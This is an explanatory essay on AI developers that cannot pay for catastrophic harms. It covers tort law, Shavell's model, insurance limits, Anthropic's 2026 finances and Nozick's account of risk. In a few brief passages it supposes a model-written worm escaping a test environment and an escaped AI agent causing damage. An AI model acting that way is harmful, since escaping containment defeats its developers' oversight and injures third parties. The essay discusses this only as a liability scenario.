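# AI developers who cannot pay for the harm they cause: compulsory insurance, bonds and libertarian rights

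## What does it mean for a company to be judgment-proof?

A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award, and so does not pay for all the harm it causes. Lawyers and economists have studied this problem for decades in connection with uninsured drivers, oil spills, chemical plants and nuclear power. More recently they have turned to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some kinds of misuse or malfunction could do so much damage that full compensation would bankrupt even the richest of these companies.

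A company is judgment-proof, in the sense now common, if it cannot pay everything it owes for a harm. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) used the term this way in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, which contains the first formal model of the subject, though some writers keep it for people who own nothing at all. In the wider sense, whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm as well as the company's assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes firms that sell AI legal services as a classic case, because many are young companies with little money and a modest number of claims could exceed all they own. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a company with large assets is judgment-proof only when the harm is catastrophic.

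Suppose that a company worth $20bn causes an accident that does $100bn of damage. The victims sue and win, and the company hands over everything it has and goes bankrupt. The victims receive on average 20 cents for each dollar they lost, or less if lenders with a claim on the company's property collect first. The company's limited wealth also affects how much its owners spend on safety beforehand. The most they can lose in a lawsuit is the $20bn, whether the accident would cost others $20bn, $100bn or $500bn, so they spend as though a $100bn accident would do only $20bn of damage.

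### The legal terms

The law professor Gabriel Weil defines a tort as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for money. His standard example, in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, is a car accident after which one driver sues the other. Tort law already covers AI developers, since everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of researchers testing a new model who prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines, whose owners may have a claim.

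Whether victims win depends on the rule the court applies. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, and he wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably do so, but note that judges are slow to add activities to the list.

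A winning plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish or deter. Weil explains on AXRP that under current American law, courts do this only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

Liability insurance and bonds can increase the money available to compensate people a company harms. With liability insurance, an insurer pays the damages the company owes to others, up to a limit. A bond is money the company sets aside in advance for possible victims, or a third party's guarantee to pay them.

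### Why libertarians have a stake in the problem

Rights-based libertarians hold that people have strong rights over themselves and their property, and that force is justified only to protect those rights. A legal ban is a threat of force, and a ban on training a model threatens people who have not yet hurt anyone and may never do so. A court that makes a company pay for a house it has burned down is responding to an actual rights violation. Compensation after harm therefore appeals to these libertarians. It leaves people free to build, drive, fly and experiment without an official deciding in advance which risks are worth taking, and it makes whoever violates someone's rights pay for it.

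All of this assumes that victims are paid. If a company may impose a risk on strangers on condition that it compensates them for any damage, a company that could never pay has not met the condition. Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, recognized this problem and discussed people who take risks without the means or insurance to cover the damage.

### Shavell's model

Shavell used a simple model to isolate the effect on safety. A potential injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, h, and the injurer has assets w. Victims cannot prevent the accident.

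The cheapest outcome for everyone together is the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)·h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer under strict liability owes h after an accident but cannot hand over more than w, so it minimises

x + p(x)·min(w, h),

where min(w, h) means whichever of the two is smaller. (Shavell's own version allows for injurers who dislike risk. This plainer one, for an injurer who cares only about average cost, follows Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*.)

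Society benefits from more spending on care until the last dollar reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. If p(x) is the probability of harm when x is spent on care, and h is the size of the harm, this happens where −p′(x)·h = 1. An injurer whose assets w are less than h can lose only w, so it stops earlier, where −p′(x)·w = 1. For example, a company with $20bn in assets that could cause $100bn of harm stops when another dollar of care would still prevent five dollars of expected harm. The poorer the injurer, the sooner it stops, and below some level of assets it takes no care because even the first dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar.

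Under negligence, an injurer who takes reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely that the injurer will have to pay. Suppose that courts set the standard of reasonable care at the efficient level, the one that minimises x + p(x)·h. An injurer with just enough assets to pay for the whole harm then finds it clearly cheaper to meet the standard, and its assets can fall some way below h before carelessness becomes cheaper. Once they fall that far, the injurer ignores the standard and takes the same low level of care as it would under strict liability.

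### A worked example

These figures are invented for illustration. An accident would do $100bn of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A precaution costing $300m a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. It is worth taking because it lowers expected harm by $500m a year (0.5% of $100bn).

But a company worth $20bn can lose at most $20bn under strict liability. Halving the chance of an accident therefore saves it an expected 0.5% of $20bn, or $100m a year, which is less than the $300m the precaution costs. The precaution pays for itself only if the company has at least $60bn in assets, since 0.5% of $60bn is $300m.

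Under negligence, a court that weighed the precaution's $500m benefit against its $300m cost would find a company careless for not taking it. Taking the precaution frees the company from its entire expected payout, which is 1% of its assets each year. That saving reaches $300m, enough to cover the precaution, once the company has $30bn in assets.

| Company's assets | Saved each year by the precaution, strict liability | Saved each year by the precaution, negligence | Does the company spend the $300m? |
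|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $100m | $200m | No, under either rule |
| $45bn | $225m | $450m | Only under negligence |
| $70bn | $350m | $700m | Yes, under both rules |
| $100bn | $500m | $1bn | Yes, under both rules |

Besides taking too little care, a judgment-proof company may take up an activity that it ought to leave alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In the $100bn case, the activity costs society at least $800m a year even if the company takes the precaution, which costs $300m and leaves $500m of expected harm. The company worth $20bn skips the precaution and expects to pay $200m a year in damages. If the activity brings in $600m a year and benefits nobody else, the company gains $400m a year by going ahead, though society as a whole would be better off without the activity.

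The company will not solve the problem by insuring itself voluntarily either. A policy for the full $100bn, priced at the expected loss, would cost $1bn a year, and four-fifths of that premium would pay for harm the company would never have had to bear. Shavell showed that an injurer that cares only about average cost buys no cover in this situation. An injurer that dislikes risk may buy it, but only if its assets are above a certain level.

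The example leaves out reputation. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work suggesting that companies fear the bad publicity of a lawsuit more than the damages, so they are probably more careful about accidents they would survive than the example implies. Reputation matters less for an accident that bankrupts them, because a company's good name is one of the assets its owners lose in bankruptcy, however large the harm. For environmental harms, at least, Trout reports strong empirical evidence that companies with limited assets take less care.

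### How far negligence helps

Ramakrishnan compares strict liability and negligence using a hypothetical AI developer with assets of just under $1 trillion. The developer can release a model cautiously, with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage, or more profitably, with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has the same 1% chance of losing everything it owns either way, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the cautious release improves its odds of persuading a jury that it acted reasonably. He argues that with so much at stake, even a modest improvement in those odds is a serious incentive.

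The argument is sound as far as it goes, but negligence claims can never cost the developer more than its assets, so the incentive here is worth at most 1% of them. That is $9bn for a developer worth $900bn and $1bn for one worth $100bn. If the riskier release would earn an extra $2bn, the smaller developer still chooses it. The jury must also see a difference between the two releases. If it would find a company careless for releasing such a model at all, the developer gains nothing from the cautious release. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude more generally that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms beyond its capitalisation, so they would add safety regulation.

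Economists also disagree about whether negligence or strict liability works better when injurers cannot pay in full. Shavell assumed that care takes effort, like paying attention at the wheel, and so does not reduce the injurer's assets. An AI company's precautions mostly cost money, which is then no longer there for victims to collect. This makes care slightly cheaper for a company that expects to lose everything anyway, and in some cases can even lead it to take too much care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, concludes that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Miceli and Segerson also let care cost money, but found that negligence leads to efficient care over a wider range of assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute the usual view and argue that negligence does better only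 under certain conditions.

For rare catastrophes, it makes little difference whether a company pays for precautions out of assets that victims could claim. If the $300m comes out of those assets, spending it reduces what the company would lose to victims, but only if an accident still happens, which has a 0.5% chance. Under strict liability, the asset level at which the company buys the precaution therefore falls only from $60bn to about $59.7bn. Under negligence, it stays at $30bn. Trout, following Shavell, makes the general point that this effect weakens as accidents become less likely.

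A more serious doubt about negligence in the case of AI is whether courts know enough to set the standard of care. In the example, everyone can see that a $300m precaution exists and that it halves the risk. Weil doubts that even the leading laboratories know how to build safe systems, and he values liability because it leaves them to work out how. But a negligence court must decide after the event which precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. If it sets the standard too low, a company can meet it, escape liability and still run a risk that was worth reducing.

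### Unpaid victims and underpriced risk

The judgment-proof problem is a failure of both compensation and deterrence, because victims go unpaid and companies treat a dangerous activity as cheaper than it is. The two failures are easy to confuse, but a change in the rules can improve compensation without improving deterrence, or the reverse, as the choice between negligence and strict liability shows.

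In the $100bn example, a company with assets of $45bn skips the precaution under strict liability, and if the accident happens the victims share $45bn. Under negligence it buys the precaution, which halves the chance of an accident, but victims of an accident that happens anyway receive nothing because the company took reasonable care. Negligence therefore halves the average harm from $1bn to $500m a year, but reduces uncompensated losses only from $550m a year (1% of $55bn) to $500m (0.5% of $100bn).

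The remedies that Shavell surveyed at the end of his paper are split in the same way between compensating victims and reducing danger. A public fund for victims, or insurance that people buy to protect themselves, can fully compensate them but gives the company no more reason to take care. Safety regulation and prison sentences can reduce the danger but don't compensate victims. Regulation also lets a company that follows every rule pay nothing for the harm that remains, so the company may engage in too much of the activity.

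Compulsory liability insurance can address both failures if the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise the policy pays the victims but makes the company less careful. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell imagined a utility worth $200m that must carry $1bn of cover. Without insurance, it might pay for extra safety inspections to protect its own $200m, but it might skip them if it were fully covered and the insurer could not tell whether they took place. His later paper *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) compares this remedy with a rule that companies must own a minimum amount before they may operate.

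Economists like Shavell want to minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions. To them, an unpaid victim is a problem mainly because people dislike bearing risk, and it hardly matters whose insurance pays. A rights-based libertarian has reason to care who pays. If victims insure themselves, they pay premiums against a danger that somebody else chose to create, and if a public fund compensates them, the money comes from taxpayers who did nothing wrong. Underpriced risk also troubles the libertarian, because more people will have their rights violated. But even a company that is efficiently careful has taken something from its victims if it harms them and cannot compensate them.

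## How much harm could AI developers and their insurers pay for?

The harm an AI developer might cause falls into four sizes, depending on who could pay for it. A company can pay for the smallest harms out of its own assets. It needs insurance to pay for somewhat larger ones. Still larger harms exceed the company's assets plus all the cover that private insurers would sell it, so some of the damage goes uncompensated. The largest would leave no working court to award damages, or nobody alive to claim them. Risks of harm in the two largest sizes are called uninsurable, because the harm is too large for any private insurer to cover or any court award to repair.

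Anthropic's dispute with a group of authors involved a harm of the smallest size. In September 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay at least $1.5bn plus interest for downloading millions of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). That was about a third of its revenue for the year, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives as $4.59bn. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole bill, as Sellers (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, but the company could pay the rest itself. Google faces a smaller claim, for more than $110m, from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Google's AI-written search summaries described an invented lawsuit by the state's attorney general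 against the company, and the company blames the summaries for $25m in lost sales.

### The most that insurers would cover

To find the limit of private insurance, Trout looked at the largest property and liability policies that insurers have written. These cover a few billion dollars each, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators. Some companies hold several, and Trout estimates that the most any company has obtained this way is $20bn.

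American property and casualty insurers, who cover damage to property and liability to others, have much more than that between them. Their surplus, meaning their assets minus what they expect to owe, is about $1.1tn. But the same surplus backs all the houses, cars and factories they insure. Trout estimates from their premiums that they have promised $30tn to $45tn of cover in total, or roughly $27 to $41 for each dollar of surplus. An insurer that staked much of its surplus on one AI developer might be unable to pay its other customers after a single accident. The $1.1tn is not a worldwide limit, because foreign insurers and reinsurers (firms that insure insurers) could add to it.

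The table applies Trout's $20bn ceiling to two invented companies, each of which has bought as much cover as insurers would sell it.

| Size of harm | Company with $1bn in assets | Company with $200bn in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Payable by the company | Up to $1bn | Up to $200bn |
| Payable only with insurance | $1bn to $21bn | $200bn to $220bn |
| Beyond all private cover | Above $21bn | Above $220bn |
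| No court or claimant left | Human extinction, or the collapse of the legal system | The same |

Insurance greatly increases the amount the smaller company can pay, but adds only a tenth to what the larger one can. Trout reached a similar conclusion about real companies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so he thought it extremely unlikely that an extra bill of $20bn would leave any of them unable to pay. He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has no obvious interest in finding that insurance would add so little.

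Trout expected the same $20bn bill to bankrupt smaller developers such as the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. Using July 2025 figures, he thought Anthropic and OpenAI would not have enough cash either, though they might be able to raise it. Investors could put in more money after a disaster, or they could rush to sell.

### Revenue, valuation and assets

Those figures are now badly out of date, at least for Anthropic. Judging what it could pay requires distinguishing its revenue, valuation and assets, which news reports often confuse. Revenue is what customers paid over some period, and the company has usually spent most of it on running costs. A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, based mostly on the profits they expect later. The amount victims can collect depends on the company's assets, such as cash, investments, buildings and computer chips.

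In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. It reported revenue of $16.3bn and a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of the year (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Neither figure is a good guide to how much harm it could pay for. Operating costs exceeded revenue by $693m, so no revenue was left over. Most of the net loss is an accounting entry. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that investors could convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it had paid nobody. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9bn more cash than it paid out over the same six months.

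On June 30, 2026, Anthropic had $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Its own proceeds from selling shares to the public in November were about $79.4bn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together these come to about $211bn, ignoring what it has earned and spent since June. In mid-2025 a $20bn award might have bankrupted Anthropic. By late 2026 it could have paid such an award ten times over and, on paper, the full cost of the $100bn accident in the worked example.

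OpenAI is harder to judge because it has not yet sold shares to the public. Reuters' sources, cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), put its annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue times twelve) at $50bn in October 2026. OpenAI declined to comment. It was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25tn, up from $852bn in March, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. Mint adds that its losses had deepened. None of these figures shows how much cash OpenAI has, so it could be as rich as Anthropic or much poorer.

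The position of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also changed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes the rocket company SpaceX as its owner, and Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $85.7bn from its own share sale in June. Older technology companies are seeking money too. Axios mentions Google's plan to raise $80bn for AI, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta wants up to $95bn.

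A high valuation helps victims if the company can sell new shares to pay them. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic had a market value of about $1.3tn, or $1.8tn counting shares that employees and others have the right to acquire. But valuations can fall quickly, even when nothing has gone wrong at the company. In October some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's worth from about $2tn to $1.5tn within a week of seeing some of its finances, and after technology shares fell in November a few were considering a figure of $1.1tn. If one of its models had just caused a catastrophe, Anthropic would probably struggle to sell shares at anything near the old price.

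The valuation matters more for deterrence, because the owners of a company worth $1.3tn lose all of that if damages wipe it out. They therefore have reason to fear awards far larger than the company's cash. Trout criticises the simple model of judgment-proof companies for counting only what a company owns now and leaving out future profits. A company can have a strong reason to prevent a $500bn accident and still be unable to compensate the victims.

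### Who collects when a company fails

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose the money they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts. Trout thought xAI less likely to be judgment-proof partly because Musk, whose fortune he put at $374bn, backed it. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but its victims could not ordinarily make him do so. Courts set limited liability aside only in unusual cases, such as when the owners have used a company as a sham. A parent company has the same protection, so if a large group develops its models in a separate subsidiary, victims may be able to collect only from the subsidiary, however rich the group is.

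Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, cover). This requirement does not make shareholders responsible for the company's debts.

If a company cannot pay everyone it owes, American bankruptcy law decides the order. Secured lenders are paid first, from the value of the particular property they have a claim on. The costs of the bankruptcy follow, along with some wages and taxes. Most accident victims are unsecured creditors, who share what remains with suppliers, bondholders and other unsecured creditors. Shareholders come last. Whether Anthropic's convertible notes are debt or shares therefore matters to potential victims. An unsecured noteholder competes with them for the company's assets, but ranks behind them once the notes become shares. Mowshowitz considers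 the notes to be effectively shares already.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power could matter even more. Reuters, quoted in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, counted at least $518bn of commitments over ten years. About 80% of that was under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800bn.

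Suppose a developer has $200bn in assets and causes $100bn of harm. If customers stay and the business carries on, it can pay the victims in full. But if the accident destroys the business, the developer also breaks its contracts with cloud companies, which might claim $300bn. Creditors then share $200bn between claims of $400bn, so the victims receive $50bn, half of what the court awarded. The cloud companies would have to deduct whatever they could earn by selling the capacity to someone else, so their claims might be much smaller. But there might be few buyers after a disaster that turned the public against AI.

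How much a developer could pay also depends on what kind of assets it has. In 2025 Trout thought that much of what AI start-ups owned would fetch little in a bankruptcy, because it consisted of algorithms, brands and the knowledge of employees who could leave for a rival. Chips are easier to sell, but a company cannot sell chips that it leases from someone else. Trout could not tell whether xAI owned or rented the 200,000 chips in its Colossus supercomputer, which he valued at roughly $4bn. SpaceX has since agreed a $40bn deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times.

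### The cover developers have

In practice, AI developers have far less than $20bn of insurance. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a Financial Times article from October 2025, reported that OpenAI had obtained cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon. The newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount, and the highest figure, according to Semafor, was $300m. All of them thought it far too little to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits that OpenAI might lose. OpenAI had by then raised $60bn from investors, so the policy added at most half a per cent to that sum.

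Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The company also tells investors that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers notes that Anthropic has agreed to indemnify others, which means reimbursing them for certain losses, without any upper limit.

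Developers also hold the insurance policies that most technology companies buy. Professional liability insurance might pay if a negligently built AI agent gave a customer wrong information or introduced a bug into its code. General liability insurance might pay if an AI system inside a machine injured somebody. Few of these policies mention AI, and American courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurance brokers told Trout they expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far.

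These policies are less likely to cover catastrophes. Trout says that they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a policy has a limit of $5m per claim and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5m in total. A faulty model that harmed millions of people might also count as a single mistake.

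### What insurers now exclude

Insurers have also begun to remove AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude them. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even when the technology is only a component of another product. AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusion but wanted the option for later.

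In January 2026 Verisk published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Verisk's ISO unit writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use. Form CG 40 47 excludes claims for bodily injury and claims over advertising, such as defamation or copyright infringement in marketing material. CG 40 48 excludes only the advertising claims, so a policy with that form could still pay for injuries caused by an AI-controlled machine. An insurer can attach either form when a policy comes up for renewal, and AI Central warns that many businesses will notice only if they read the small print.

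It is unclear how many policies now contain such exclusions. AI Central expected them to spread quickly, based on Verisk's account of strong interest among insurers. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. However, filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and the same article describes the rollout so far as limited. According to the article, older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents and professional services, are a bigger worry for now because insurers can also apply them to AI claims.

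The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they also matter to developers and victims. If a model's mistake injures someone and the business that used it has lost its cover, the victim has more reason to sue the developer, whose own policy may contain the same exclusion.

### Correlated losses

Insurers usually rely on accidents being unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses a policy that pays $1m if an AI system causes an accident, and each business has a 1% chance of one each year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100m. The number will almost always lie between 70 and 130, so an insurer with $150m available is very unlikely to run out.

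Suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model and that the only danger is a fault in it, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year and would affect them all. The average cost is still $100m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. It needs about 67 times as much money on hand to keep the same promise. Losses like these, which tend to happen together, are called correlated.

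Many companies build their products on a few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at a single company, but not a developer's mistake that led to thousands of claims at once. He also said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover the developers themselves.

Correlation between claims helps to explain why insurers avoid covering even modest AI losses. A $1m policy looks safe on its own, but the insurer may have sold thousands like it without knowing which customers depend on the same model. A very large catastrophe could also lower the value of the shares and bonds that insurers own, just when they need to sell them to pay claims.

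### New policies for AI

Some insurers have started to sell separate AI cover. In March 2026 HSB, part of the German reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers injuries from AI-controlled physical systems, property damage from AI-generated instructions, and advertising claims over AI-written content. HSB's examples are modest, such as a customer who floods a kitchen by following a chatbot's installation guide, or a heating and cooling system that leaves a floor slippery. The Australian insurer QBE now covers fines under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, for customers who can show they comply with its governance rules.

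Neither product is aimed at the developers of the most capable models, and other new policies can be narrowly worded. According to Bloomberg Law, some pay only if the accident involves a model that the customer declared in advance and used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. A strict reading of that exclusion could rule out most large language models, since Anthropic admits in its prospectus that developers cannot fully control a model's output.

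### Harms on the scale of a pandemic

Like Ramakrishnan, the law student Ben Gil Friedman thinks that no AI company could pay for a bad enough catastrophe. His *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* compares such an event with COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16tn, and adds that somebody might use AI to release a more destructive virus. Anthropic's $211bn and a full $20bn of insurance would together cover about 1.4% of $16tn. The whole surplus of the American property and casualty industry would cover about 7%.

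Friedman's argument is consistent with Trout's finding that the largest companies can pay. Trout chose the $20bn figure because it was the most that insurers might cover, and he deliberately took no view on how much damage an AI catastrophe would do.

The comparison overstates what a court would order a developer to pay. A pandemic's cost to society includes the lost income of people who never fell ill, and American courts often refuse to compensate such purely financial losses. A jury might also blame the person who released the virus more than the company whose model helped. But even if a developer owed only a tenth of the $16tn, that $1.6tn would be more than seven times what Anthropic had in late 2026 and more than American insurers' entire surplus. Friedman would make rival developers pay part of the excess. His estimate of the danger is harder to use, because nobody has a reliable figure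 for how likely AI is to cause a pandemic.

Insurance premiums would not reflect much of this damage. If a policy pays at most $20bn, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $20bn or $16tn, so it has no reason to charge more for the risk of the larger one.

### When nobody is left to sue

Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%. No amount of money set aside would compensate anyone for extinction. A company's owners and employees have a powerful reason to avoid it because they would die too, but the threat of a lawsuit afterwards gives them no additional reason.

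Trout accepts that no private insurer can cover extinction, but argues that liability and insurance might still reduce the risk indirectly, to the extent that smaller catastrophes and extinction have the same causes. A developer that improves its control over its models because it fears a $20bn damages award for an escaped AI agent might also make a much worse escape less likely. Precautions against copyright claims or defamatory chatbots would do little to prevent extinction.

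## What did Nozick say about risk-takers who cannot pay?

Some harms that AI might cause are too large for any developer and its insurers to pay for, so a libertarian has to decide whether a company may run those risks at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked the general question of whether people may do things that might injure others if they could never pay for the injury. His book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. He needed an account of risk because even a minimal state stops people from punishing wrongdoers themselves, on the grounds that their methods might hurt the innocent.

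Nozick held that people's rights limit what anyone may do to them, even for the sake of a greater good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he based this on the separateness of persons: each person has only one life, and a benefit to someone else does not make up for a loss in it. He called entering another person's protected sphere of body or property without consent a boundary crossing. Burning down a neighbour's house is an obvious boundary crossing, and lighting a stove next door carries a small chance of causing one.

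### How much risk violates a right?

Nozick admitted that he could not say how large that chance must be before the act violates the neighbour's rights. A single cut-off probability seems wrong, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise is much less serious than a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. He therefore considered a limit on expected harm. An act would violate someone's rights if

p·h ≥ v,

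where p is the probability of harm, h is a measure of its size, and v is a fixed value that is the same for all acts.

The difficulty is choosing v, the level of expected harm at which an act violates someone's rights. Natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If v is therefore one cent, anything with a one-in-100-million chance of destroying a $1m house violates the owner's rights, because the expected harm is one cent. Lighting a stove would probably count. If v is instead $100, people may light their stoves, but stealing $50 doesn't violate rights either. A theorist who sets no minimum for certain harms has no obvious reason to set one for risks. Nozick thought that a future theory might sort risky acts by something other than their probability or expected harm, but he knew of no satisfactory one.

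People also accept some risks and reject others that are just as large. Nozick compares a mine or railway with someone who forces passers-by to play Russian roulette, using one bullet and so many chambers that the danger is the same. People tolerate the railway because it is useful. But somebody has to judge which activities are useful enough to justify their risks, and nobody has that authority in a society without a government.

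### Three ways to treat a risky act

Without a line to rely on, Nozick listed three ways to treat an act that risks a boundary crossing:

1. Ban it, and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm follows or they pay for the harm.
2. Allow it, provided that whoever does it pays the people they actually harm.
3. Allow it, provided that they pay everyone they put at risk, whether or not any harm follows.

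Ordinary liability requires an injurer to pay the people actually harmed, so it breaks down when the injurer cannot pay. Paying everyone at risk would avoid part of this failure. The $20bn company in the earlier example skipped a $300m precaution that would have halved its 1% yearly risk of a $100bn accident. If it had to pay people in advance for the expected harm, it would owe $1bn a year without the precaution, or about $3 per person in the United States, and $500m with it. It would therefore buy the precaution. If the activity earned only $600m a year, the company would give it up, because the precaution and the payments together would cost $800m. Its limited assets would no longer distort its choices, because it would pay for the whole risk before an accident instead of a fraction of the harm afterwards.

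Compensating victims is harder. Nozick pointed out that the people at risk could pool their payments and use the money to compensate whoever was harmed. But a pool that received $500m a year would take 200 years to collect $100bn, so an early accident of that size would leave most of the loss unpaid. Somebody would also have to estimate the risk correctly. Nozick objected that measuring every risk and paying everyone exposed to it would be enormously expensive, though he seems to have thought this the fairest of the three arrangements. Paying people in advance also has an advantage when the risk is fatal, because they can spend the money while they are alive.

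He also considered a cheaper scheme from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death. For example, each person accepts some danger from other people's cars and in return may drive. Nozick saw that this would be unfair to some people, such as children who die in accidents before they are old enough to impose risks themselves.

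### People without money or insurance

Paying only those who are harmed is much easier to administer, but it works only if the risk-taker has the money. Nozick asked whether someone violates another person's rights by acting "without sufficient means or liability insurance to cover its risks", and whether others may forbid or punish this.

Banning risky acts by people who could not pay for the harm they might cause is harsher than making people pay for the harm they do cause. Under a duty to pay, the law punishes only drivers who cause damage and fail to pay for it. Under a ban, it also punishes a penniless driver who gets home safely, although she has crossed no one's boundary. Nozick worried about how far such a ban would reach, because an enormous number of ordinary acts increase the risk to others. A tenant who cooks dinner, for example, might burn down a block of flats worth more than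 she will ever earn. Forbidding all such acts to people who could not pay for the harm would leave them very little freedom.

If the law lets people take risks when they cannot compensate those they might harm, the victims bear the losses. Nozick objected by asking, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" For example, if a tenant causes a fire that destroys her block, her neighbours lose their homes and she cannot afford to replace them.

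Nozick's main example is a person with epilepsy who wants to drive. This person might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, in which case a ban would protect nobody and would force him to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Other people cannot tell in advance which drivers with epilepsy will be harmless, and Nozick asked why a harmless one should bear the full burden of their ignorance.

Nozick never directly answered his question about whether risky acts violate rights when the person could not pay for the harm. He turned instead to the terms on which others may forbid such acts. He also treated inability to pay and excessive danger together as reasons for a ban. The driver with epilepsy illustrates the second reason, since he might be rich and fully insured. The passage therefore raises the judgment-proof problem but does not work through a case of it. Readers have to infer from the rule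 Nozick proposed next what he would have allowed others to do about a careful driver with no money or insurance.

### The Principle of Compensation

Under Nozick's Principle of Compensation, people who ban an act because it might harm others must compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages. They may forbid a driver with epilepsy to drive, but they must make up for what he loses by not driving. This also discourages excessive bans. If the public values the extra safety less than the compensation it would owe him, it will not want to pay, and he will keep driving.

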